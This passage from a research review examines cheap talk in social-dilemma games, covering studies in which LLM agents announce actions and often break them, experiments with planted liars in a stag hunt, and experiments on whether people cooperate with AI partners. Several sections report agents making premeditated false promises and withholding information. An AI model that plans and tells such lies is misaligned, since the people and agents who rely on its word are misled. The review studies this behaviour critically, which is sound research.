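- **El Farol Bar.** Agents who go to the bar get 10 if fewer than half the group goes and lose 5 otherwise. Staying at home gives 0.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma.** A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if somebody volunteers, but everyone loses 5 if nobody does.
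- **Weakest Link.** Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5, pays 2 per unit, and receives 3 for every unit of the lowest effort in the group.

The premeditation rate measures how often a broken announcement already differed from the agent's plan:

**premeditation rate = broken announcements that also differed from the private plan ÷ all broken announcements**

In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, groups of Claude agents made 1,000 announcements and broke 267. Of the broken announcements, 262 had differed from the plan, so the premeditation rate is 98%. The next table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in single-model groups, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

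| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| Public goods | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Fishing | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.2 (28) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

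Each model's honesty varied by game. GPT broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its announcements, Claude between 0% and 61.9%, and Llama between 10.2% and 98.6%.

Across all 18 conditions, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated, and Shi and colleagues conclude that agents usually plan to break them. They treat GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception, but there are others. The rate is above 90% for every model only in the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game. In both, the selfish choice is the same whatever the others announce, so an agent can settle on it in advance. In the El Farol Bar and the Volunteer's Dilemma, the best choice depends on what the others do, so an agent that speaks early may have good reason to change its mind after later announcements.

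The rate also depends on the protocol. The prompts showed each agent its written plan again before it announced and before it acted, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan for consistency. A written plan also may not reflect the computation behind a choice.

A follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested whether the protocol explains the high rates. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulation and could write whatever they liked. Their prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Agents with shared goals had about four rounds of impulsive deception for every premeditated one, and the ratio was reversed among competing agents. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, agents withheld information without sending any deceptive message. Agents that have to announce an action every round can't do this, so some of them may lie where they would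 otherwise have kept quiet.

### False promises and false threats

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama agents broke their announcements about equally often, but in opposite directions. All five GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2.00, the payoff for universal defection. Llama agents ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, and they earned 2.99 on average, just below the 3.00 payoff for universal cooperation.

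GPT's false promises can count as deception under Taylor and Bergen's definition, but Llama's false threats can't. Llama's announcements were also easy to decode, because in a game with two options, an announcement that is false 98% of the time is as informative as one that is true 98% of the time, once the listener knows the pattern.

The trust scores did not reflect this difference. On the scale from 1 to 5, Llama agents gave each other an average of 1.07, slightly less than the 1.17 that GPT agents gave each other. The prompt defined 1 as "will definitely defect/lie", which combines defecting and lying in one score, but Llama agents lied in nearly every round and almost never defected.

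### Four patterns over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns of honesty over time. The rate of broken announcements stayed high, fell almost at once, fell gradually or rose. The table gives examples, with average payoffs in the last two columns.

| Model and game | Broken, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Payoff, round 1 | Payoff, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
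| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| GPT, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Claude, fishing | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

Claude's deception rate in the Diner's Dilemma fell from 100% to 6%, but the agents kept defecting and their payoff didn't change. In round 1, they promised to order the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. From round 2 on, they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it.

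In the public goods game, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate how much the agents gave on average from their payoffs. Claude agents all announced a contribution in round 1 but gave nothing. By round 10, they were giving about 2.1 of their 5 tokens and doing what they had announced 92% of the time. GPT agents became just as honest, but by then they were giving almost nothing.

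In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a false promise can hurt everyone, including its sender. In round 1, 98% of Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 groups, so everyone lost 5. GPT agents increasingly broke their announcements in this game. This may reflect free-riding, as Shi and colleagues suggest, but the average GPT agent earned less as broken announcements became more common.

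In Weakest Link, agents have no reason to announce a high effort and then choose a lower one if they expect the others to match the announced effort. Claude agents announced and chose the maximum effort in every round and earned the full payoff of 5.00. GPT agents kept to about 85% of their announcements but earned only 0.62 on average, so agents can be fairly honest and still coordinate badly.

### Mixed groups

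The largest sign of exploitation came when Llama played the Diner's Dilemma with other models. This table shows average payoffs per round for groups in which one agent ran on a different model from the other four:

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff, speaking first | Others' payoff | Lone agent's payoff, speaking last | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
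| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 5.54 | 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted for all ten. A lone Llama agent earned even less when it spoke last, after hearing every other announcement, than when it spoke first.

The agents' orders can also be worked out from their payoffs. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so in any round a diner with the expensive dish finishes 5 points ahead of a diner with the cheap one. The gap of 1.55 between a lone Llama that spoke first and the four GPT agents therefore means that Llama ordered the expensive dish 31 percentage points less often than they did. Combined with the payoff levels, this implies that GPT ordered it practically every time and Llama about 69% of the time. Among four Claude agents,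 Llama ordered it about 48% of the time, compared with 1% among other Llamas. Llama adapted to the agents around it, but it still cooperated often enough to finish well behind the GPT and Claude agents.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama treating announcements as binding and adjusting its own action to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The payoff gaps are clear, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. Expecting the others to order the cheap dish doesn't make it profitable to do the same, so Llama would also need a tendency to reciprocate. In its own groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish after hearing the others announce the expensive one, which is hard to reconcile with treating announcements as binding.

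The researchers also measured how often one model's action matched the other's announcement. When a lone Llama spoke first among Claude agents, its order matched their announcements 55% of the time, and their orders matched its announcements 80% of the time. If Llama were following the Claude agents' announcements, its rate would probably be the higher one. But matching doesn't prove following, because an agent that always orders the expensive dish matches every announcement of it.

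Llama may be more inclined to cooperate in this game regardless of the messages it receives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines this possibility in a different social dilemma by placing a model beside five scripted partners that follow fixed rules. A similar test with scripted announcements could show whether the announcements lead Llama to order the cheap dish.

Claude and GPT earned the same because both nearly always ordered the expensive dish. Shi and colleagues report that both began with false promises and announced their orders truthfully by round 4. This may be true of a lone GPT speaking first among Claude agents, which broke 21% of its announcements over the ten rounds, far below the 96.7% in all-GPT groups. But when a lone Claude spoke first among GPT agents, Claude broke 44% and GPT 66%. Agents that are honest from round 4 on can break at most 30% over ten rounds,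 so the description can't be true of that group.

The results were stranger in groups with two minority agents. Two Llamas among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, while the GPT agents earned 1.53. This would mean that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, the opposite of what they did in the other arrangements. Shi and colleagues don't explain the reversal. There is a similar one in the fishing game, where Llama agents broke 15% to 18% of their announcements when one GPT agent joined four of them, but 92% when two GPT agents joined three. The model labels may have been switched in some of these results, so the figures for one minority agent are safer to use.

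A model can also earn more than others without exploiting them. In the El Farol Bar, a lone Claude speaking last among Llama agents earned 8.51 more than they did. The Llamas mostly stayed at home, so Claude could go to an uncrowded bar without reducing their payoffs. The paper's text, however, puts the gaps in that game below 0.40.

### Liars planted in a stag hunt

Scripting a liar makes it easier for researchers to control the source of a false promise. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player Stag Hunt with one-word messages. Hunting stag yields 10 if all four players do it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds, and the agents could see the full record of earlier rounds.

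The main group consisted of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. The researchers replaced one or two of them with a program that always sent "stag" and hunted hare. In another condition, the program sent the same word but hunted hare only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag:

| Scripted liars | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
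| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunting hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The rules of the stag hunt require all four agents to cooperate, so one constant liar is enough to prevent full cooperation. The experiment adds evidence of how the other agents react. Nearly all believed the liar once, and most then switched to hare. El Mir and colleagues report that half of the honest agents' choices were still "stag", but that average includes round 1. From round 2 on, the share was about 38%.

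A group with a constant liar can't restore cooperation, so the other players do best by hunting hare for 3 points a round. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hare for the rest of every game, and models that did this averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13, and these two averaged 0.45. In one game, after the liar had hunted hare for four rounds, Qwen interpreted the repeated cooperative messages as a sign of growing trust.

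Recovery was possible when the program hunted hare only half the time. If the other three agents had always hunted stag, each would have averaged 5 points, more than the 3 for hare. Stag was worth choosing only if an agent thought there was at least a 60% chance that both honest partners would choose it too. But all four players hunted stag in only 12% of rounds, and the honest agents averaged 2.37 points, less than if they had all stuck with stag or all switched to hare.

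The models' reactions also depended on the group they played in. GPT-4o always switched permanently to hare in the two four-player groups that included it, and sometimes hunted hare before anybody had betrayed it. In larger groups with a different mix of models, it switched permanently in only 5 of 11 and 5 of 16 games.

A game that doesn't require unanimity would be a better test of how many liars a group can tolerate. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) varies how many agents must hunt stag for the hunt to succeed, and inverts some agents' reports. But for its groups of three and five, it has no matching condition in which every agent is honest, so it can't show how much damage the false reports did.

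### Hiding some of the messages

El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could see whose message, without planting a liar. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, one central agent saw everything and the others saw only its word. The researchers told some groups about the restriction and hid it from others. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag:

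| Messages visible | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, except to that agent | 0% | 80% |

The groups that didn't know about the ring cooperated perfectly, so missing messages alone can't explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who know about hidden messages start to worry about what the unseen players intend.

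The prompts also differed in other ways. Agents who knew about the restriction were told to consider what unseen players might have said and were asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version of the prompt omitted the number of players and removed the unseen players' past actions from the record, so an agent in the ring might have thought it was playing with only two others. Cooperation differed by 30 percentage points between the two versions even when every message was visible, so the wording evidently affected cooperation by itself.

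El Mir and colleagues conclude that a planted liar does more damage in a restricted network. In a star network, honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time with a liar at the centre and 28% with a liar elsewhere. But agents in the same network hunted stag only 24% of the time when there was no liar, so a liar away from the centre did no visible harm beyond that of the network itself.

Private messages can also fail to raise cooperation. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation in groups without a manager was 59% with no messages, 92% with public messages and 70% when all messages were private. Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time with no messages and 31.5% with only private ones. A record of broken promises is less useful to a group if each member sees only some of the promises.

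### Does a shared history keep agents honest?

Giving agents a history of past rounds often made their announcements more accurate but seldom made the agents more cooperative. In theory, the two need not go together, because an agent can stop breaking its word either by cooperating or by announcing that it will defect. Once nobody believes its promises, it loses nothing by announcing defection.

Claude's rising contribution in the public goods game is the clearest sign that history can also support cooperation. By the grim-strategy formula, cooperation in that game needs a continuation probability of at least 0.58, compared with 0.79 in the Diner's Dilemma, where Claude never began to cooperate. These results fit the theory, but two games and one model are too little to confirm it. The prompts that Shi and colleagues print also contain no statement that more rounds will follow. Agents could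 infer this from earlier rounds, but in round 1 they had no stated reason to protect their reputation.

The groups also stayed together for the whole series, which makes a bad reputation more damaging. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation fell when partners changed, and none of these experiments tested whether promises would help in that case.

Shi and colleagues ran no condition without announcements, so Claude might have learned to contribute just by watching what the others did. Testing the same groups without announcements would show whether it did. More rounds would also help, because Claude's average payoff was still rising in round 10.

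## Experiments in which people talk and play with an AI

The agents in the last few sections played only with other machines. When an agent plays with a person, it has to persuade someone who may feel no obligation to a machine and may doubt that it will do what it says. People often cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game, which researchers call the machine penalty. Several experiments provide evidence on whether conversation can remove this penalty.

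### An algorithm with ready-made phrases

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues gave a learning algorithm a fixed set of phrases, at a time when language models could not yet hold a conversation. A version without speech had cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people did no better.

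The talking version, S#, works out a set of simple strategies from the payoffs before the game begins. Some offer a deal and punish a partner who departs from it, others keep to a deal without punishing, and one learns from experience. S# then repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how much each strategy could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration level, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable.
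2. If its partner has proposed a plan, it keeps only the strategies that fit the proposal. If none is left, it ignores the proposal.
3. It follows one of the remaining strategies for m rounds and then adjusts its aspiration level:

**new level = λᵐ × old level + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds**

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level changes. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the level is 3.2 and λᵐ is 0.9. Steady cooperation yields 3 a round, which is below the level. But if S# tries to exploit its partner and ends up earning 1 a round, the level falls to 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.98, and S# can then accept an offer to cooperate.

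S# chooses its messages based on the strategy it is following and what has just happened. When its strategy is to offer a deal, S# first proposes the deal and threatens to punish any departure from it. It then praises a partner who complies and complains about one who doesn't. If the partner has profited from breaking the deal, S# announces a punishment, expresses pleasure while carrying it out, and then says that it forgives the partner. The same strategy produces both the messages and the moves, so S# usually does what it proposes. It stops talking if its partner keeps ignoring its proposals, and it listens less to partners who don't follow their own proposals.

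In the final study, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other repeated games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. They could send only the phrases available to S# (19, according to the 2017 preprint *Cooperating with Machines*). Talk doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether two people played each other or a person played S#.

Two copies of S# did better still. Without talk, they cooperated about as often as people who could talk, and with talk they cooperated far more consistently. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. People often abandoned cooperation after it was established, nearly always to their own disadvantage, and many broke their promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept cooperating and kept their promises, assuming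 the rest of their play stayed the same.

The results may have depended on participants not knowing that they were playing with an AI. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) cites a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in which bots drew more cooperation from people than other people did, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing with bots. It also cites *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting and colleagues, 2021), which tested S# on an undisguised talking robot. People and the robot cooperated more efficiently than pairs of people did, but people cooperated less with the robot than with each other. That experiment used only one game and one robot.

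### Exploiting a machine that seems friendly

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish. Karpus and colleagues tested this with one-shot games and no communication. The AI agents imitated how people had played, and participants knew that the system was being developed to reason like a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 70 points each and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector got 100 and a lone cooperator nothing. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated and the percentage who expected their partner to do so:

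| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected it of a person | Expected it of an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75 | 34 | 79 | 83 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 | 36 | 59 | 52 |
| Chicken (same payoff order as Snowdrift) | 69 | 56 | 67 | 70 |
| Stag Hunt | 86 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

Participants didn't expect significantly less cooperation from the AI in any of these games, so distrust can't explain much of the gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71% of those who expected a person to cooperate also cooperated, compared with 54% of those who expected an AI to. The gap was largest in the trust game, where the second player knew that the first had already cooperated and could exploit this without risk. It was small and not significant in the Stag Hunt, where letting down a cooperative partner costs a player money. This fits the explanation Karpus and colleagues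 favour, that people are more willing to exploit a machine than a person when they gain from it.

The evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker than that from the trust game. The 13-point gap is significant on the one-tailed test the researchers used (p = 0.028), but a two-tailed test would give about 0.055.

Other experiments without chat also found that people cooperate less with machines, at least in some countries. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, studied 346 students in Spain using one-shot and finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. The students exploited programs that they expected to cooperate. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people,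 while participants in Japan cooperated as much with the agents as with people.

### Free conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos let people write freely to an AI in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their 234 participants each played seven supergames with Dvorak and Fehrler's payoffs (37, 30, 17 and 0) and continuation probability (0.8). The partner was either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person, and participants knew which. The AI had no memory of earlier supergames, so each one was like playing with a new partner. Participants received £5 plus 8 pence for each point they earned in one randomly chosen supergame.

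The table shows how often participants themselves cooperated, in per cent:

| Partner and chat | Participants | Laboratory | All rounds | First rounds | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | Birmingham | 48.9 | 57.7 | 54.8 |
| AI, one chat before each supergame | 72 | Lancaster | 84.1 | 91.5 | 84.0 |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | Lancaster | 84.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 |
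| Person, chat before every round | 54 | Birmingham | 76.3 | 82.8 | 80.0 |

One conversation raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. The effect appeared in the first round, before participants had seen their partner play.

With chat before every round, participants cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with the AI than with a person. The difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. The gap in mutual cooperation was larger, with both players cooperating in 83% of rounds with the AI and 69% with a person. But mutual cooperation also depends on the partner's choices, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected on a cooperator, so this gap is weaker evidence of how people treat an AI.

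Both important comparisons also involve a change of laboratory. The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while those without chat and those with a human partner played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to make no difference because the students, instructions and software were similar. The change of laboratory is unlikely to explain the 35-point rise, but it could explain much of the 8-point difference.

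### Inferring strategies from choices

Because a cooperation rate doesn't show whether somebody would keep cooperating after a betrayal, Anwar and Georgalos used the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method. This method compares each participant's choices with the choices that various strategies would have produced against the same partner. It allows for mistakes by assuming that a player departs from her strategy with a small probability, γ, in each round.

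Suppose the partner cooperates in round 1, defects in round 2 and cooperates in rounds 3 to 5 (C, D, C, C, C), and the participant plays C, C, D, C, C. If γ is 0.1, each match with a strategy contributes a factor of 0.9 and each mismatch a factor of 0.1:

| Strategy | What it would have played | Matches | Probability of the observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, D, C, C | 5 | 0.590 |
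| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C, C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim | C, C, D, D, D | 3 | 0.007 |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D | 1 | 0.0001 |

If half the population played tit-for-tat and half always cooperated, the probability of seeing these choices would be 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.5 × 0.066, or about 0.33. The method repeats this calculation for every participant and finds the population shares and γ that make all the observed choices together most probable.

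Anwar and Georgalos estimated these shares for their participants, in per cent:

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Punish for two rounds | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |

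The clearest result is that constant defection almost disappeared when people could talk. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The claim about the AI is less secure. Even with chat every round, strategies that respond to defection had a combined share of 54% with the AI, compared with 40% for constant cooperation. The 25-point difference in the share of constant cooperators between AI and human partners was also not quite significant (p = 0.062).

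The strategies are hard to tell apart when cooperation is high, because every strategy in the table except constant defection leads to the same choices until somebody defects. About 16% of rounds came after a defection in the two groups that chatted with the AI, compared with 47% in the group that didn't. Some players who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have faced a defection.

GPT-5.2's play was most often closest to tit-for-tat. Cooperation broke down in 64% of supergames without chat and in 27% to 32% with it. The human defected first in 99.6% of the breakdowns without chat and in 82% to 95% of those with chat, depending on how often the players could talk. Some of the remaining breakdowns began with both players defecting at once.

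### Whose promises and threats?

Anwar and Georgalos wrote a program to analyse the conversations by looking for phrases that express, for example, a promise, a threat or a rule for later rounds. On conversations not used to develop it, the program's strategy label matched the label human coders had agreed on in 87% of cases. Two human coders working separately had agreed with each other in 77% of cases.

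The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each element. Here a "message" is everything one player wrote in one chat.

| Element | AI, one chat | People to AI, one chat | AI, every round | People to AI, every round | People to people, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or promise | 98 | 39 | 99 | 27 | 45 |
| Threat to punish | 96 | 11 | 64 | 2 | 0 |
| A strategy for the repeated game | 98 | 21 | 80 | 3 | 3 |

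GPT-5.2 typically said that it would cooperate as long as its partner did and would otherwise retaliate. People wrote far less about strategy, especially to each other. The median message between people was two words long. When they could chat every round, people mentioned payoffs in 14% of their messages to the AI and 6% of their messages to each other. The AI's long messages may have invited longer replies, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI, to allow for the delay in its replies, but only 40 with another person. The higher rate of payoff mentions with the AI therefore does not necessarily mean that people thought harder when playing with it.

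According to the abstract, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. But the underlying figures combine people with the AI, and the AI made nearly all the statements. When a speaker had promised to cooperate if the partner did, and the partner had done so or the game was just starting, the speaker cooperated in 94% to 98% of cases. In the one-chat group, GPT-5.2 wrote about 418 of the 441 statements behind the 94% figure.

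The threats also came mostly from GPT-5.2. With chat every round, speakers threatened punishment in 108 cases after their partner had defected in the previous round, and they then defected in 54 of those cases. The people in this group made only about 14 threats in total, so at least 94 of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2, and the result is weak evidence about whether people bluff. GPT-5.2 defected in between 43% and 57% of its cases, depending on what the people did.

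The test also doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, because some of the apparent bluffs may have been offers to resume cooperation. After a defection, a player might write "Let's both cooperate now, but I'll defect if you do it again", and then cooperate. The program would find a threat and the test would count it as not carried out, although the player had kept her word.

There is less evidence about people's own promises. In the group that chatted with the AI every round, people stated a strategy for the repeated game only 26 times and followed it 22 times. People who made a commitment to another person cooperated in their next choice 85% of the time, compared with 78% after messages without a commitment, but the difference was not significant. The 85% rate is close to the 89% of promises that participants kept in the study by He and colleagues, but most people who made no commitment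 also cooperated.

### Why one conversation may be enough

Dvorak and Fehrler had found that, between people, talking before every round raised cooperation by about 11 points more than talking before only the first round. With the AI, the difference was less than 1 point. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that players had little to repair in later conversations because GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten supergames, followed the strategy it announced and rarely defected first.

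The payoffs help explain why that first conversation mattered so much. A participant who cooperates throughout with GPT-5.2 can expect 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points in a supergame. If she always defects and it retaliates permanently, or copies her last move, she can expect 37 + 0.8 × 17/(1 − 0.8) = 105. Constant defection therefore earns her 45 points less, a loss of £3.60 at 8 pence a point. When they can chat, she learns from GPT-5.2's messages at the start that it will cooperate and will retaliate if she defects. Otherwise she has to discover this by playing, although GPT-5.2 opens with cooperation almost every time.

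Participants without chat seem to have learned some of this from experience. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three supergames and in 52% in the last three. Participants who could talk every round exchanged messages with the AI in only 849 of the 1,620 rounds, perhaps because further conversation seemed unnecessary to them.

But cooperation still broke down in more than a quarter of supergames with chat, so players still had breakdowns to repair. Players in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment also had more to discuss because some signals were false, whereas all signals in the new experiment were accurate. The new experiment had no group of human pairs who chatted only once, so the accurate signals, rather than the AI, may explain why later talk didn't help.

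### Conversation with a new partner each time

Conversation might matter less if an exploited machine can't retaliate. Wang, Song and colleagues tested this case in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) with 1,152 students in China. Each participant played ten Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new partner. Before each choice, both players wrote two free messages. In the main setting, participants knew whether they were playing people or "intelligent machines".

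The agents ran on GPT-4, and each had one of three personalities. Cooperative agents sought the best joint result, selfish agents sought the best result for themselves, and fair agents balanced the two with a slight preference for themselves. The researchers never told the agents which action to choose or whether to keep their promises.

All three kinds of agent often reached an agreement to cooperate with their partner. People cooperated with fair agents as much as they did with other people, but they cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and even less with selfish ones. They also broke more promises to every kind of agent than to people.

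The most informative result is that cooperative agents still faced the penalty, even though they talked well, almost always cooperated and kept their word. Talking with a friendly partner therefore isn't enough to remove it in this setting. This agrees with how people treated trusting AI partners in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues.

Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to partners who cooperate conditionally, but acknowledge that the finding is a correlation. The personalities may also have changed how persuasively the agents wrote, and fair agents reached more agreements than the others. Since the agents had instructions to review past games, some may have broken promises because people had defected against them earlier.

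Other work suggests that talk can help even without repetition. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Niszczota and colleagues (2025) in which communication increased people's cooperation with language models in one-shot games. They also cite Bogliacino and colleagues (2023), who found that AI-written promises were more frequent than human ones but people believed each one less, so overall trust and efficiency remained similar. A reader has reason to discount promises that are easy to produce, as with the compulsory promises in Dawes's experiment.

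A partner's record can make a promise more convincing. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), between 60% and 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner, whether a person or an AI, consistently did the same.

### Talk, repetition or a friendly partner?

Anwar and Georgalos say that the machine penalty disappears with communication, but their experiment can't show that there was a penalty to remove, because it had no group of people who played each other without chat. Participants who played an AI without chat cooperated 49% of the time, compared with 26% for people who played each other without chat in Dvorak and Fehrler's older experiment. This comparison gives no evidence of a penalty. It doesn't show that people prefer an AI partner either, because the false signals in the older experiment made cooperation riskier.

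They link the frequent defections against a cooperative AI to the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues observed. But exploiting a partner pays in a one-shot game, whereas constant defection against GPT-5.2 loses money. People who kept defecting may have misjudged how the model would respond.

Repetition alone is also an unlikely explanation, since participants in the experiment without chat played seven supergames with GPT-5.2 and still defected about half the time. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people's bias against known bots also persisted in a repeated game. Friendliness alone was not enough to bring about cooperation in the one-shot games, with or without talk.

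Talk, repetition and GPT-5.2's consistency together most plausibly explain why people cooperated with it so much. People learned from its messages how it would respond, repeated play meant that a defector would lose from that response, and GPT-5.2 then behaved largely as it had said. Even selfish people would have good reason to cooperate under those conditions, so they need not have felt bound by a promise to a machine. Cooperation with the fair agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues is harder to explain by self-interest, because people had nothing to gain from cooperating with a partner they wouldn't meet again. But every group in that experiment could talk, so it doesn't show how much of the cooperation was due to talk.

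An experiment to separate these influences would need human and AI partners, each with and without chat, in both one-shot and repeated games. The AI would always cooperate in some groups and retaliate against defection in others. If talk itself removes the penalty, people who chat with the AI should cooperate with it as often as they do with a person, even when it never retaliates.

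## Talk between agents in richer settings

A Prisoner's Dilemma has two options and four payoffs, so an agent that wants to cooperate knows how. Agents that share a fishery, fight for territory or bargain over a lease first have to work out what cooperating would involve. They can use messages to work this out as well as to make promises, and it is hard to tell from the results which use mattered.

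### A fishery with a monthly meeting

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk freely. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but if it falls below 5, the lake never recovers. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

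The lake can recover fully each month if the group takes no more than half the stock, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, and everyone must then cut back to 6 tons for the lake to return to 100. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each, whereas each would have caught 20 if everyone had kept to 10 a month. GovSim therefore keeps the central feature of a social dilemma, along with cheap talk, but the agents have to calculate the cooperative choice themselves.

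Most of the 15 models couldn't sustain the resource. Each had 15 runs, five in each version, and the table shows the five best:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
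| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Four of the weaker models used up the entire resource in the first month of every run. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, so these agents had no chance to discuss the resource before it was gone.

Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussions for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Overuse, the share of choices above the sustainable limit, rose by 22%. (The paper's introduction gives a 21% reduction with talk.) This supports the finding that talk can raise cooperation in a repeated dilemma. But the researchers chose these models because they had done well with talk, so we can infer little about weaker ones.

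Discussion may have helped mainly by letting the agents settle on a sustainable catch, with promises playing little part. In most conversations, they agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and how often a model did so correlated closely with how long its groups survived. In a discussion, the five agents can correct one another's arithmetic. They can also agree on a common number to aim for, which they need in a fishery but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

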